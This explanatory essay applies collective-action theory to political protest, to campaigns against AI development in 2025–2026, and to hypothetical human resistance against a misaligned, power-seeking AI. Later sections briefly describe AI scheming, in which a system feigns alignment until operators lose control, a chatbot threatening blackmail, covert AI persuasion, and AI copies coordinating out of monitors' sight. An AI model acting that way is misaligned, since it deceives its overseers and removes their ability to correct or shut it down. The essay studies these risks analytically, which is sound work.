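Navalny's team suspended the weekly protests in early February 2021, partly to protect its offices from mass arrests. It closed the offices in April, before the final court ruling, but this did not protect the staff. A court later sentenced Lilia Chanysheva, who had run the office in Ufa, to seven and a half years in prison, and another court lengthened the sentence. Navalny died in an Arctic prison in February 2024, and Chanysheva left Russia in a prisoner exchange that August. In January 2025 a court jailed three of Navalny's lawyers, and that November the supreme court designated his foundation a terrorist organisation.

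The September 2021 election is the most useful comparison with 2011. The opposition accused the government of fraud both times, but almost nobody marched in 2021. The loss of Navalny's network is an obvious explanation, but the authorities were also using the pandemic to ban gatherings, penalties were much higher than in 2011, and many people had just seen the winter protests fail.

Russians could still protest without the network after the war began. On the day of the invasion, people went out in dozens of cities, many after seeing calls on social media. Detentions are a poor measure of turnout, because they also depend on how many people the police choose to arrest, but protests that led to 15,000 detentions were not negligible. The protesters had no local organisation to help them continue once the first shock had passed. It is hard to know how much that mattered, since the new laws were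 also frightening and many of the war's strongest opponents emigrated.

### What censors and police look for

Internet censorship in China is evidence of what another government fears. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) collected posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors could read them. Their software later checked whether each post was still there. Censors removed about 13% of the posts, mostly within 24 hours.

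King and colleagues wanted to know whether the censors were trying to suppress criticism or to stop people from acting together. They had divided the posts into 85 topics, and they found 87 sudden surges in discussion of individual topics. They identified the event behind each surge and compared the share of posts removed during the surge with the share removed on the same topic at other times.

| Event behind the surge | Average change in the share of posts removed |
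|---|---|
| Could bring people together, such as a protest | Up 27 percentage points |
| Government policy | Down 1 point |
| Other news | Down 4 points |

Censors were no more likely to remove posts that attacked the country's leaders than other posts. When posts about a protest surged, they removed those that supported the government as well as those that criticised it. They also removed many posts about a false rumour that iodised salt protected against radiation, which had sent crowds to buy salt after the Fukushima nuclear accident. On one local website they removed praise for an environmental campaigner whom the central government supported, probably because he had a record of organising people.

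This fits the view that a government can survive widespread discontent if discontented people cannot coordinate. The study shows what the censors prioritised, but it does not show whether censorship works. King and colleagues cite an estimate that China had 180,000 protests and similar incidents in 2010, so local protest was common despite censorship. They also could not observe posts that automatic filters blocked or that people were afraid to write, which may have included some of the criticism most dangerous to the government.

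Evidence from Guatemala suggests that disrupting organisers reduces protest. *Political Repression and the Destruction of Dissident Organizations* (Sullivan, 2016) analysed national police records from 1975 to 1985, during the country's civil war. Dissent fell significantly after the police attacked the hidden work of building an organisation, such as holding meetings, training members and raising money, but increased when they attacked protests already under way.

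This may be partly because few people witness a raid on a secret meeting, whereas many see an attack on a march. The meeting also matters more to future protests, because without it there may be nobody to plan them. In the companion study *Undermining Resistance* (Sullivan 2016), the police looked for this early planning to anticipate protests, and concentrated on groups with radical demands.

Police do not choose their targets at random, however, and may have raided meetings in places where a movement was already weakening. To test for this, Sullivan used changes in how fully human rights groups had reported earlier abuses, because these might alter police behaviour without directly affecting the dissidents. The results agreed with the main study but offer only modest support. The same measure of reporting had to account for both kinds of repression, and its estimated effect on them changed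 direction from one month to another. Sullivan also acknowledges that heavy repression could itself have made abuses harder to report.

An earthquake provided a better test, because the police could not choose where it struck. Liu and Sullivan found that the security forces could no longer watch new movements where it did most damage to local infrastructure. Dissidents organised there, and the police used more violence because they could not stop the movements early. The violence declined as the state recovered. Earthquakes also leave people homeless and bring neighbours together to rebuild, so weaker surveillance may not be the only reason that movements grew.

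### When removing leaders fails

Arresting a popular leader can produce the protest it was meant to prevent, as Navalny's arrest did in January 2021. Six months earlier, police had arrested Sergei Furgal, the elected governor of Khabarovsk in Russia's far east, and tens of thousands of people marched there week after week. The authorities waited for the crowds to shrink before starting to break them up.

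Removing organisers did not prevent mass protests in Belarus in 2020. Before the presidential election that August, the government jailed two of the main challengers to Alexander Lukashenko and a third fled. Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya, the wife of one of the jailed men, ran instead. After officials declared Lukashenko the winner, more than 100,000 people marched in Minsk on several Sundays, even though Tsikhanouskaya had left the country under pressure. Lukashenko kept power through mass arrests and the loyalty of the security forces, not because the opposition lacked leaders.

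In Hong Kong, several leaders of the 2014 democracy protests were in prison when the marches against the extradition bill began in June 2019. Protesters chose many of their tactics through online forums and messaging groups, so there was no central leadership to arrest. But the Civil Human Rights Front, an established coalition, organised the largest marches. It dissolved in 2021 while under police investigation, a year after the national security law had made such marches far more dangerous.

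Courtois and colleagues say that the failure of the leaderless Arab revolutions of the 2010s renewed researchers' interest in leaders. The revolutions in Tunisia and Egypt brought down presidents but ran into difficulty afterwards, when better-organised groups, such as Egypt's army, competed for power. Organisers may matter less for gathering a crowd than for turning its success into a lasting government.

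These cases are compatible with Sullivan's findings if the effect of repression depends on the kind of target. Arresting a famous opponent gives people a shared grievance and an obvious day to protest, whereas closing a regional office removes the people who would have arranged the next march. Navalny's offices were public, unlike the secret meetings in Guatemala, but closing them still provoked much less protest than arresting him. Organisers are also easier to replace in a movement's first weeks, when supporters are hopeful, than after years of arrests and emigration.

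Exiled organisers still have some influence. In March 2024 Navalny's associates abroad backed a plan for opponents of Putin to go to their polling stations at noon on the last day of the presidential election. Long queues formed in Moscow and other cities. Voting was legal, so taking part carried little risk, and people could see that others shared their views. The official result still gave Putin 87% of the vote, and the people in the queues had no local organisation to tell them what to do next.

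## Opposition to AI development in 2025 and 2026

Marching against an AI company in London or San Francisco is much less risky than marching against the government in Moscow. Courts, voters and legislators can restrain a company, so opposing one is a different problem from resisting a misaligned AI that is seeking power. Opposition to AI companies is still a useful test of Olson's prediction that small groups with concentrated interests will organise and large groups with diffuse ones will not.

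| Group | Who belongs to it | Signs of organisation |
|---|---|---|
| People worried about catastrophe | Millions of members of the public | About 1,000 people at a London march in November 2026 |
| Neighbours of planned data centres | Hundreds or thousands of residents at each site | 843 local groups in the United States by mid-2026 |
| The AI industry | A few large developers and their investors | More than $100 million for a single political fund |

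### Many signatures, few marchers

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the technology would be safe and until the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed. In a poll of American adults that the institute released with the statement, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is known to be safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.

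Far fewer people have protested. PauseAI campaigns for an international pause in developing the most advanced AI systems. Two people attended its British branch's first protest in 2023, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). By mid-2025 the branch's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50, its director recalls in *One Year of PauseAI UK* (Miller, 2026). PauseAI (2026) put turnout at more than 300 on 28 February 2026, and *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* (CiudadCCS) reports about 1,000 marchers on 21 November. Two weeks later, hundreds joined a London march that Extinction Rebellion helped to organise, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026).

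Turnout in San Francisco, where several of the companies are based, has not grown in the same way. Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) reports nearly 200 protesters in March. About two dozen people came to a rally on 17 September (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*), five days after the head of Anthropic publicly called for slower development. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reports that about two dozen also gathered at OpenAI's office on 20 October, during a walkout in 50 American cities and campuses. Work may have kept some people away from those two protests, which were on a Thursday morning and a Tuesday, whereas the February and November marches in London were on Saturdays.

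Stop AI, a small group in the San Francisco area, asks more of its members. Police arrested several of them in 2025 for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices.

Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British campaign within days in September 2026, after news of AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10% chance of human extinction by 2030. If 20,000 signed up, at most 5% of them marched in November. Such low turnout is not unusual. Most of the Hong Kong students who planned to march in 2016 also stayed at home.

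### Neighbours of data centres

Residents have organised much more widely against AI data centres. Data Center Watch, a research project of the company 10a Labs, tracks this opposition across the United States.

| 2026 | Local opposition groups | Projects blocked or delayed | Value of those projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 833 | 75 | About $130 billion |
| April–June | 843 | 45 | $68 billion |

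The count of 833 comes from Stan's *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (2026), and the later figures come from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The 45 projects were more than half of the large developments that the researchers began tracking that quarter. According to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), the number of groups had more than doubled since the end of 2025, and Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban.

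Olson's arithmetic fits this contrast. Suppose a resident expects a data centre to cost them 10,000 in noise, higher bills and lost house value, and thinks that speaking at a hearing raises the chance of refusal by one percentage point. Speaking is then worth 100 to them on average. Someone who values protection from an AI catastrophe at 100,000, but has a one-in-a-million chance of being decisive, gains an average of 0.10 by marching. The resident's expected gain from acting is a thousand times larger, although they have only a tenth as much at stake.

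The difference does not seem to come from how many people support each cause. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* gives a figure close to the 64% who told the Future of Life Institute's pollsters they wanted superhuman AI delayed or stopped. But people may hold one opinion more strongly than the other, which a yes-or-no question does not measure.

Residents can also take their complaint to local officials. A data centre usually needs permission from these officials, who hold hearings and depend on local votes, while no company has to hold a hearing before it trains a new model. The groups may therefore owe their success more to this access than to their size. A better test of Olson's theory would compare similar towns that do and do not require local approval for a data centre.

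The figures are also limited because they include the number of groups but not the size of each, and they combine cancelled projects with delayed ones. A developer refused in one county can also build in another, so residents can get what they want without slowing AI development much.

### Industry money

In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other backers launched Leading the Future with more than $100 million. The fund supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Meta also reported spending more than $25 million on federal lobbying in 2025, though that total covers all issues, not just AI. By contrast, PauseAI operated on less than $600,000 over three years in more than 15 countries.

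This fits Olson's idea of a privileged group, in which at least one member gains enough from a collective good to pay for all of it. If light regulation is worth $10 billion to the industry, a company with a tenth of the market gains $1 billion and could sensibly pay the whole $100 million itself.

AI companies want different policies, however. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Concentrated interests organised, as Olson predicted, but they did so on both sides of the debate over safeguards.

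A diffuse public can also influence policy without joining anything, because voting takes little effort and politicians compete for votes. According to Swenson's (2026) Associated Press report, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Democrats who won back control of Congress in November 2026 stressed the need to regulate AI. Voters had many other reasons to choose them, so we can infer little from the result about how much AI mattered.

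### Can the developers slow down together?

The leading developers are few enough to watch one another closely, yet they have struggled to coordinate a slowdown. In July 2026 senior employees at several of these companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the whole industry to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

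Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies, alleging that these statements amounted to an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for an exemption. On their reading of antitrust law, companies may not agree to slow down together, even though competition punishes a company that slows down alone.

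There is good reason for legal suspicion of cooperation between firms, because the ease of cooperation that Olson saw in small groups also allows a few firms to fix prices at the expense of millions of customers. The customers are a latent group, and a subscriber who has lost a few dollars is unlikely to sue alone. This suit seeks to represent subscribers nationwide. Lawyers in such cases can usually take their fee from what the class wins, which makes them political entrepreneurs of a kind.

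Amodei had foreseen the legal difficulty and, in his essay, asked the government to mediate the companies' talks or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an antitrust exemption.

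A waiver would let the companies talk, but talking is enough only if they are playing an assurance game. The San Francisco protesters in March seem to have assumed this, since they wanted the leading developers to pause at the same time. In *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem*, the philosopher Juvshik describes something closer to a prisoner's dilemma. A company that keeps developing AI while its rivals pause gets ahead of them and still benefits from their caution, so Juvshik argues that only enforceable rules that extend across borders will work.

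The executives' public agreement does not show which game the companies are playing, because in a prisoner's dilemma, too, every company would like its rivals to slow down and has reason to praise the idea. A company's actions after inspectors had confirmed that its rivals had slowed would be more informative.

de Neufville (2021), in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, points out that such problems also differ in whether success depends mainly on one actor or on contributions from many. A slowdown resembles Popkin's dyke, since a single gap may be enough to spoil it. If each of five developers is 90% likely to keep an agreement, the chance that all five do is 59%. With ten it is 35%. New companies can also enter the race, and the Trump administration wants American developers to stay ahead of Chinese ones. The group is small today, but nobody can guarantee that it will stay small.

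### Suing on everyone's behalf

On 12 November 2026, the consumer advocacy organisation Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a California court to stop five companies from developing or deploying new AI models. If they won, everyone who fears the technology would benefit, including people who had never donated to the plaintiffs.

Swenson reports that the nonprofits say the threat from AI has forced them to divert resources from other planned work. They probably make this claim because California's unfair competition law lets private plaintiffs sue only if they have lost money or property, so exposure to a danger that everyone shares is not enough. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court held that an organisation can meet this test by spending staff time to counter a threat to its mission, as long as the work was not just preparation for the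 lawsuit.

Olson's by-product theory explains part of this. Public Citizen already had staff and donors from its work on drug prices, campaign finance and other issues, so it did not have to recruit a movement before going to court. Another plaintiff, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, shares its name with the group behind the October walkout. That group began only in August, but its founders came from climate campaigns, civil rights organisations and national unions. Olson's theory explains less well why donors give to these organisations without getting much in return.

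Relying on other organisations worked less well for street protests. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 22 partners, including a nurses' union and the climate group Sunrise Movement. Bloc recruitment should have brought in some of their members, but the protest at OpenAI drew roughly one person per partner. Endorsing a protest is much easier for an organisation than persuading its members to leave work. A lawsuit needs only a few people, and each can make a noticeable difference.

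### Why do worried people stay at home?

Free riding would lead to low turnout, but turnout would also be low if people doubted the danger, thought protest was useless or had more pressing concerns.

Parfit's argument about tiny chances of helping millions makes free riding a weaker explanation here than in most of the earlier cases, at least for people who care slightly about strangers. Suppose someone values their own life at 10 million and the life of each of the other 8 billion people at a thousandth of that, and thinks a successful campaign would cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Success is worth about 800 billion to them, so a one-in-a-billion chance of it is worth 800, far more than a free afternoon. Few people do such sums, and concern for others may not grow in proportion to their number. But if someone accepts the figures and still stays at home, free riding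 is probably not the only reason.

Disbelief in the danger, or not having heard of it, must have kept some people from joining before September 2026. The benefits of a pause were just as public before that month's news as after it, so free riding alone cannot explain why tens of thousands of people suddenly signed up. Believing in the danger is not enough to make people protest, either. In *thoughts on the pause ai protest* (2026), the writer expects superintelligence to kill everyone, but had never been to a protest before the London march that February and came away with mixed feelings. The writer also thought some of the other concerns about AI, such as its water use, were "dumb". A broad coalition can bring in more people while making the march less attractive to some of those who are most afraid.

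There is much less evidence about perceived influence and competing priorities. The four explanations do predict different responses to new information:

| Explanation | What the person thinks | What should make them more likely to march |
|---|---|---|
| Free riding | Enough others will go | Learning that turnout will be low |
| Disbelief | The danger is small or distant | Stronger evidence of danger |
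| Low perceived influence | Marching will change nothing | Evidence that earlier protests changed policy |
| Other priorities | Work, family or another cause comes first | A more convenient time, or a link to the other cause |

Researchers could use PauseAI's September sign-ups as McAdam used the Freedom Summer application forms, to identify people who showed an interest but may not have marched. They could ask a sample of these people about all four explanations before the next march, give randomly chosen groups different true information, and then record who came. The sample would need to be larger than the Hong Kong experiment's. London would have one advantage over Hong Kong, because few people in London expect a large march to provoke a violent crackdown, so fear of the police would be an unlikely reason if a forecast of high turnout kept people at home.

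## Resisting a misaligned AI: a large group or a small one?

Campaigners today are trying to influence companies, courts and legislators. If an AI were already seeking power, those able to stop it might be one company's staff, a few governments or millions of workers. Olson's theory predicts a different outcome for each group.

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Nobody has yet had to resist one that was trying to take over, so this case is hypothetical. The best-supported part of the case is that AI systems sometimes do things nobody intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and hack them, but calls it unclear whether such incidents foreshadow more harmful behaviour.

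The claim that a misaligned AI would seek power rests mostly on argument. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), resources and freedom from constraints help with almost any goal, so systems with different goals might all seek them. Its evidence comes from simple environments, such as a game of hide-and-seek in which AI agents learned to seize movable blocks and build barriers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that such power-seeking poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

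The claim that an AI could overpower humanity is even more speculative, although *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers it plausible for a sufficiently intelligent system. The free-rider question matters only while people can still win, because otherwise one more resister would not change the outcome.

### How individual efforts combine

Who can free ride depends on how people's efforts combine. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) compared goods that depend on everyone's total effort with goods that depend only on the best or the worst effort. Other goods appear only once contributions reach a threshold. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates Hirshleifer's types with city walls, but flood defences work equally well. Suppose three households spend 1, 4 and 7 days on their flood defences.

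| Type | What they build | Result | Whose extra day would help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | One wall that every day's work strengthens | 12 days' worth of protection | Anyone's |
| Best shot | Three walls, of which only the strongest matters | 7 days' worth | The household that worked 7 days |
| Weakest link | One wall in three sections, which floods at the lowest | 1 day's worth | The household that worked 1 day |
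| Threshold | A pump that needs 10 days' work | The pump runs | Nobody's |

The pump would not run without the household that worked 4 days, because the other two supply only 8 days between them.

With a best-shot good, all but one person can free ride. With a weakest-link good, people who hold back also reduce their own protection, but nobody gains by doing more than the least active member. The group therefore faces an assurance game and may get stuck at a low level of effort. Hirshleifer concluded that groups fall short of the ideal by less with weakest-link goods than with total-effort goods, and by more with best-shot goods. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found strong support for this pattern.

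Real cases are often less extreme. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, point out that the world benefited from having two polio vaccines, even though one might have been enough. They liken the milder version of best shot to strategic substitutes and the milder version of weakest link to strategic complements.

Resistance to an AI could take any of these forms, depending on what the AI needs to keep running.

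| Who can stop the AI | How their efforts combine | Olson's type of group |
|---|---|---|
| One developer that can shut it down | Best shot | Privileged |
| A few states and firms that control its chips and power | Weakest link or threshold | Intermediate |
| Millions of people whose daily work it needs | Threshold | Latent |

### One developer with an off switch

Suppose the AI still runs only on its developer's computers. The company can save everyone by switching it off, and its executives would otherwise die with everyone else. That makes humanity a privileged group, because one member gains enough from the shutdown to carry it out even if no one else helps.

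The executives may still not act. Suppose one of them values their own life at 10 million and would lose 2 million in shares and salary by shutting the system down. Considering only their own interests, they should shut it down only if they think the chance that the AI will kill everyone is above 20%. If they also value each of 8 billion other lives at a thousandth of their own, the break-even chance falls to about one in 40 million. But someone who cares about strangers may also believe that the AI will save many of them by curing diseases, which is a reason to keep it running.

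It would be hard to determine how dangerous the AI is. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes scheming, in which an AI pretends to be aligned while covertly pursuing other goals. Such an AI might keep up the pretense until its operators could no longer control it. The company might therefore have to give up a valuable product on weak evidence.

Rivalry also reduces the benefit of shutting down. If other developers are about to finish similar systems, shutting one down hardly reduces the danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two competing firms whose AI can advance past a slowly rising safety threshold. When the firms are level, both pause if they are slightly above the threshold but race if they are far above it. This may be because the model assumes that each further step adds no more to the risk than the last, so firms already in great danger have little to lose by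 continuing. If the risk rose sharply at some level of capability, firms approaching that level would have more reason to stop.

Several engineers inside the company may be able to shut the system down, and each may wait for someone else to do it. *Let George Do It* describes this as the Volunteer's Dilemma, a game the sociologist Andreas Diekmann introduced in 1985. Suppose each engineer gains 100 if the system is shut down and loses 10 by acting. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, all engineers are equally likely to act, and each faces a 10% chance that none of the others will. With two engineers, each has a 90% chance of acting, and the chance that nobody acts is 1%. With ten, each has a 23% chance of acting, and the chance that nobody acts rises to 7.7%. Peña et al. (2024) note that success also becomes less likely in larger groups when the task needs more than one volunteer.

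However, *The volunteer's dilemma explains the bystander effect* (2021) reports that people in need got help sooner and more often in larger groups. It attributes this to altruistic bystanders, whom a larger group is more likely to include. Oliver and Marwell expected large groups to succeed for the same reason. The company can also avoid the dilemma by deciding beforehand who must act.

### A few states and firms

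Once the AI runs in several countries, one company's off switch is no longer enough to stop it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) identifies computing power as the main point where governments could intervene, by limiting access to advanced chips, monitoring their use or shutting them off.

If the AI can survive on one country's chips, every country with enough chips to run it must act. Varian's model implies that the state with the least to gain relative to its costs then decides the outcome. Suppose five states would each lose 50 billion by switching off their data centres. Four of them value safety at 200 billion, but the fifth values it at only 30 billion and refuses. The four could pay it a little over 20 billion to join them, or about 5 billion each, and still come out about 145 billion ahead apiece. The payment is a selective incentive, although each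 of the four would prefer the others to pay it. If the AI promised the fifth state a military or commercial advantage worth 300 billion for refusing, the four would have to pay about 80 billion each.

If the AI instead needs at least 60% of its chips, states that control more than 40% can disable it without help from the rest. A single uncooperative state can no longer prevent success, but each state has more reason to hope that the others will act.

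In the weakest-link case, it could help if states acted in turn. Varian shows that when one participant can see what the other has done, they reach the best of the possible outcomes instead of getting stuck at a low one. A state that visibly switched off its own data centres could therefore reassure the others, provided they all wanted the AI gone. But rivals may not trust one another enough for this to work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) describes states' fears that even joint safety research could improve a rival's AI or reveal sensitive technology.

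The group could also grow. *The Closing Window* (2026) discusses a plan to move large clusters of chips into monitored data centres before anyone builds a catastrophically dangerous AI. If such an AI already existed, governments would also have to monitor every small cluster able to run it, which might be too difficult. An intermediate group of governments would then depend on a much larger number of chip owners.

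*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes building an "Off Switch" in advance, which is the technical, legal and institutional capacity to shut down dangerous AI projects worldwide. States could support this without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, but each could still try to leave the expense to the others.

### Millions of workers

An AI that had escaped its developer's control might still need people to run power stations, repair equipment and guard buildings. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people have always had this kind of leverage in human societies. Governments need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they must meet at least some of people's needs. As evidence, the paper cites states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can be less responsive to them.

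They forecast that AI could remove this leverage by replacing people in the economy, government and security forces. Competition gives companies and states enough reason to replace people even without a misaligned AI that seeks power, but such an AI would benefit from the change.

Suppose the AI needs 600,000 of a million maintenance workers to turn up each day. A strike by more than 400,000 would stop it. No individual striker would make a noticeable difference, so the workers are a latent group. If automation reduces the number of workers the AI needs to 100,000, a strike must include more than 900,000 people to succeed, and the AI can break it by paying one worker in ten to keep working. If automation then removes the need for workers entirely, a strike can no longer stop the AI.

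Hirshleifer thought that disasters bring out unselfish behaviour because survival may depend on each person doing their duty, as with a weakest-link good. As long as a strike needs only 400,000 of the million workers, up to 600,000 can free ride without causing it to fail. Automation makes the strike more like a weakest-link good, so each worker has less opportunity to free ride, but the strike also becomes easier to break.

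People might also fail to recognise when to act. In the gradual disempowerment argument, companies that refuse to replace people with AI lose business to those that do, while many users find AI helpful. Each step benefits someone privately but reduces everyone's influence.

Workers may be able to act through a smaller group. A million people may maintain the system while a few hundred operate the electricity grid. If those operators can cut the AI's power, they are an intermediate group, and the other workers only need to support them.

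### Tullock's calculation when everyone's life is at stake

In Tullock's calculation, a public good affects a person's decision only in proportion to their chance of being decisive. The table shows this calculation for an ordinary worker and for an official who controls an important power supply. The worker's private cost, 17,000, comes from the earlier example of a revolt with a 20% chance of winning.

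| | Ordinary worker | Official |
|---|---|---|
| Value of own survival (*G*) | 10 million | 10 million |
| Chance of being decisive (*d*) | One in a million | One in 20 |
| Expected benefit (*d* × *G*) | 10 | 500,000 |
| Private cost of resisting | 17,000 | 200,000 |
| Gain from resisting | −16,990 | 300,000 |

Even with their own life at stake, the worker does better by staying out. The official should resist, even though doing so requires a much greater personal sacrifice. As before, concern for other people's survival could change the worker's decision.

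The threat of extinction also changes the punishment term. If the AI will kill everyone unless the resistance wins, people who stay at home die too, so joining a failed revolt adds no punishment. That removes 16,000 from the worker's private loss and leaves them only 990 worse off by resisting. A modest sense of duty or some anger would then be enough to make them resist.

This depends on people believing that defeat means death. An AI that still needed workers would have a reason to spare obedient ones, which would restore the punishment for rebelling. It could also reward collaborators, though they would have to consider whether it would keep its promises once it no longer needed them.

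Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make surveillance wider and more accurate, which could weaken the protection people get from being in a crowd. Human police can arrest only so many people, but an automated system that could identify every marcher and freeze their bank accounts would be as dangerous to each person in a large crowd as in a small one. Each peaceful march in Leipzig made the next look safer, and such a system could prevent that. Automated forces would also have no soldiers who might refuse an order to fire. An AI that could predict unrest might remove organisers before a protest began, as Russia's government has tried to do. These are predictions about future systems, although the surveillance technology already exists in less powerful forms.

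### Persuasion and organising

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in experimental conversations about British policy. AI changed people's views by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, and by 4.1 points more after the debaters had practised against it. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited AI to human speed and message length, so it probably came from the amount of information AI delivered. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

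AI's effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. After about four and a half months, they found no effect on a new decision to donate. A resistance movement might therefore benefit more from using AI recruiters just before a strike than from using them to build lasting commitment.

Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act, because someone convinced that resistance is necessary can still leave it to others. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but that AI's effects on attitudes did not predict its effects on behaviour. Signing a petition involves almost no effort or risk, so this is weak evidence that AI could persuade people to risk prison.

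A misaligned AI might try to influence people without their noticing. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved support by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. About 40% of the group never encountered the argument. On average, people in the group rated their chatbot as more biased than other users rated theirs, and were less willing to keep using it.

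This is good evidence that a few discreet remarks in ordinary conversations have little effect. It is weaker evidence about an AI that also controlled news and social media. Velez and colleagues also deliberately kept their chatbot restrained. An AI could also discourage resistance without changing anyone's opinion of it, by convincing people that nobody else would join, but neither experiment tested this.

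Resisters could use AI tools to find supporters, translate messages and arrange conditional promises. In the strike example, workers could pledge to walk out only if 450,000 signed. Nobody would then risk striking almost alone, which would help in an assurance game, but free riders could still leave the pledging to others. If the list of names leaked, it would also put the signers in danger, as happened to Navalny's supporters.

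Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion could help grassroots groups compete with richer opponents but could also strengthen people who are already powerful. Companies that supply AI could decide which positions their models can be used to promote. People resisting a misaligned AI would have a similar problem unless their tools ran on a system outside that AI's control.

### Would AI copies free ride?

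The AI might consist of many copies of one model, which would have to cooperate. Free riding depends on a conflict between what is best for one member and what is best for the group. A copy that valued only the group's total payoff would not face that conflict, and might accept being shut down if that helped the others enough. Identical copies may also reason alike, so each could expect that if it held back, the others would too.

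*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models lineages of AI copies that can act for people or for themselves. In the model, full alignment is harder to sustain when every copy must act alike than when each chooses independently. But the model assumes this coordination, so it cannot show that real copies would achieve it.

Copies of one model need not share a goal, since each might aim to preserve itself or work for a different user. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, found that teams in which each agent served a different user did worse as a group than a single agent serving everyone. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning language models become free riders in public goods games.

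Agents that think alike can also coordinate badly. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave 50 GPT agents a routing tip and a warning that others might follow it. The agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty, although any one of them could have saved 69 minutes by switching. Giving each agent a different number may be enough to fix this kind of problem. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to divide themselves among eight jobs. Numbering them raised the average number of jobs completed from 6.0 to 7.25 for one model and from about 5.0 to 7.25 for another, but made no difference for a third.

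A shared goal does not ensure that anyone takes responsibility for it, either. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single Claude agents and teams of nine to write a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch nearly every case and keep costs low, but no program could do both. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 1 point for one less capable model and about 5 points for another.

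The teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it was missing patients or try to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, and these three behaviours accounted for 20 of those points. On another task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview's gap was only 3 points, and the same behaviours accounted for less of it. The most reliable remedy was to give one agent authority over the safety of the whole system and have a coordinator write a safety document for everyone.

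This differs from free riding, because no agent kept anything for itself by ignoring the problem. The agents mostly stuck to the parts they had been given. Their failure also offers little reassurance to people resisting a misaligned AI. Programs that missed more patients generally cost less, so the teams were neglecting safety rather than failing at everything. A misaligned team could also appoint a leader. Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Claude models working on ordinary tasks, and copies plotting against people might behave differently.

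Such copies would first have to find out which others shared their goals. Tullock's discontented lieutenant had the same problem, because rulers forbid any talk of removing them. Developers can make it harder for copies to find allies by monitoring what they write to one another. Monitoring would help less if each copy could correctly assume that the others shared its goals.
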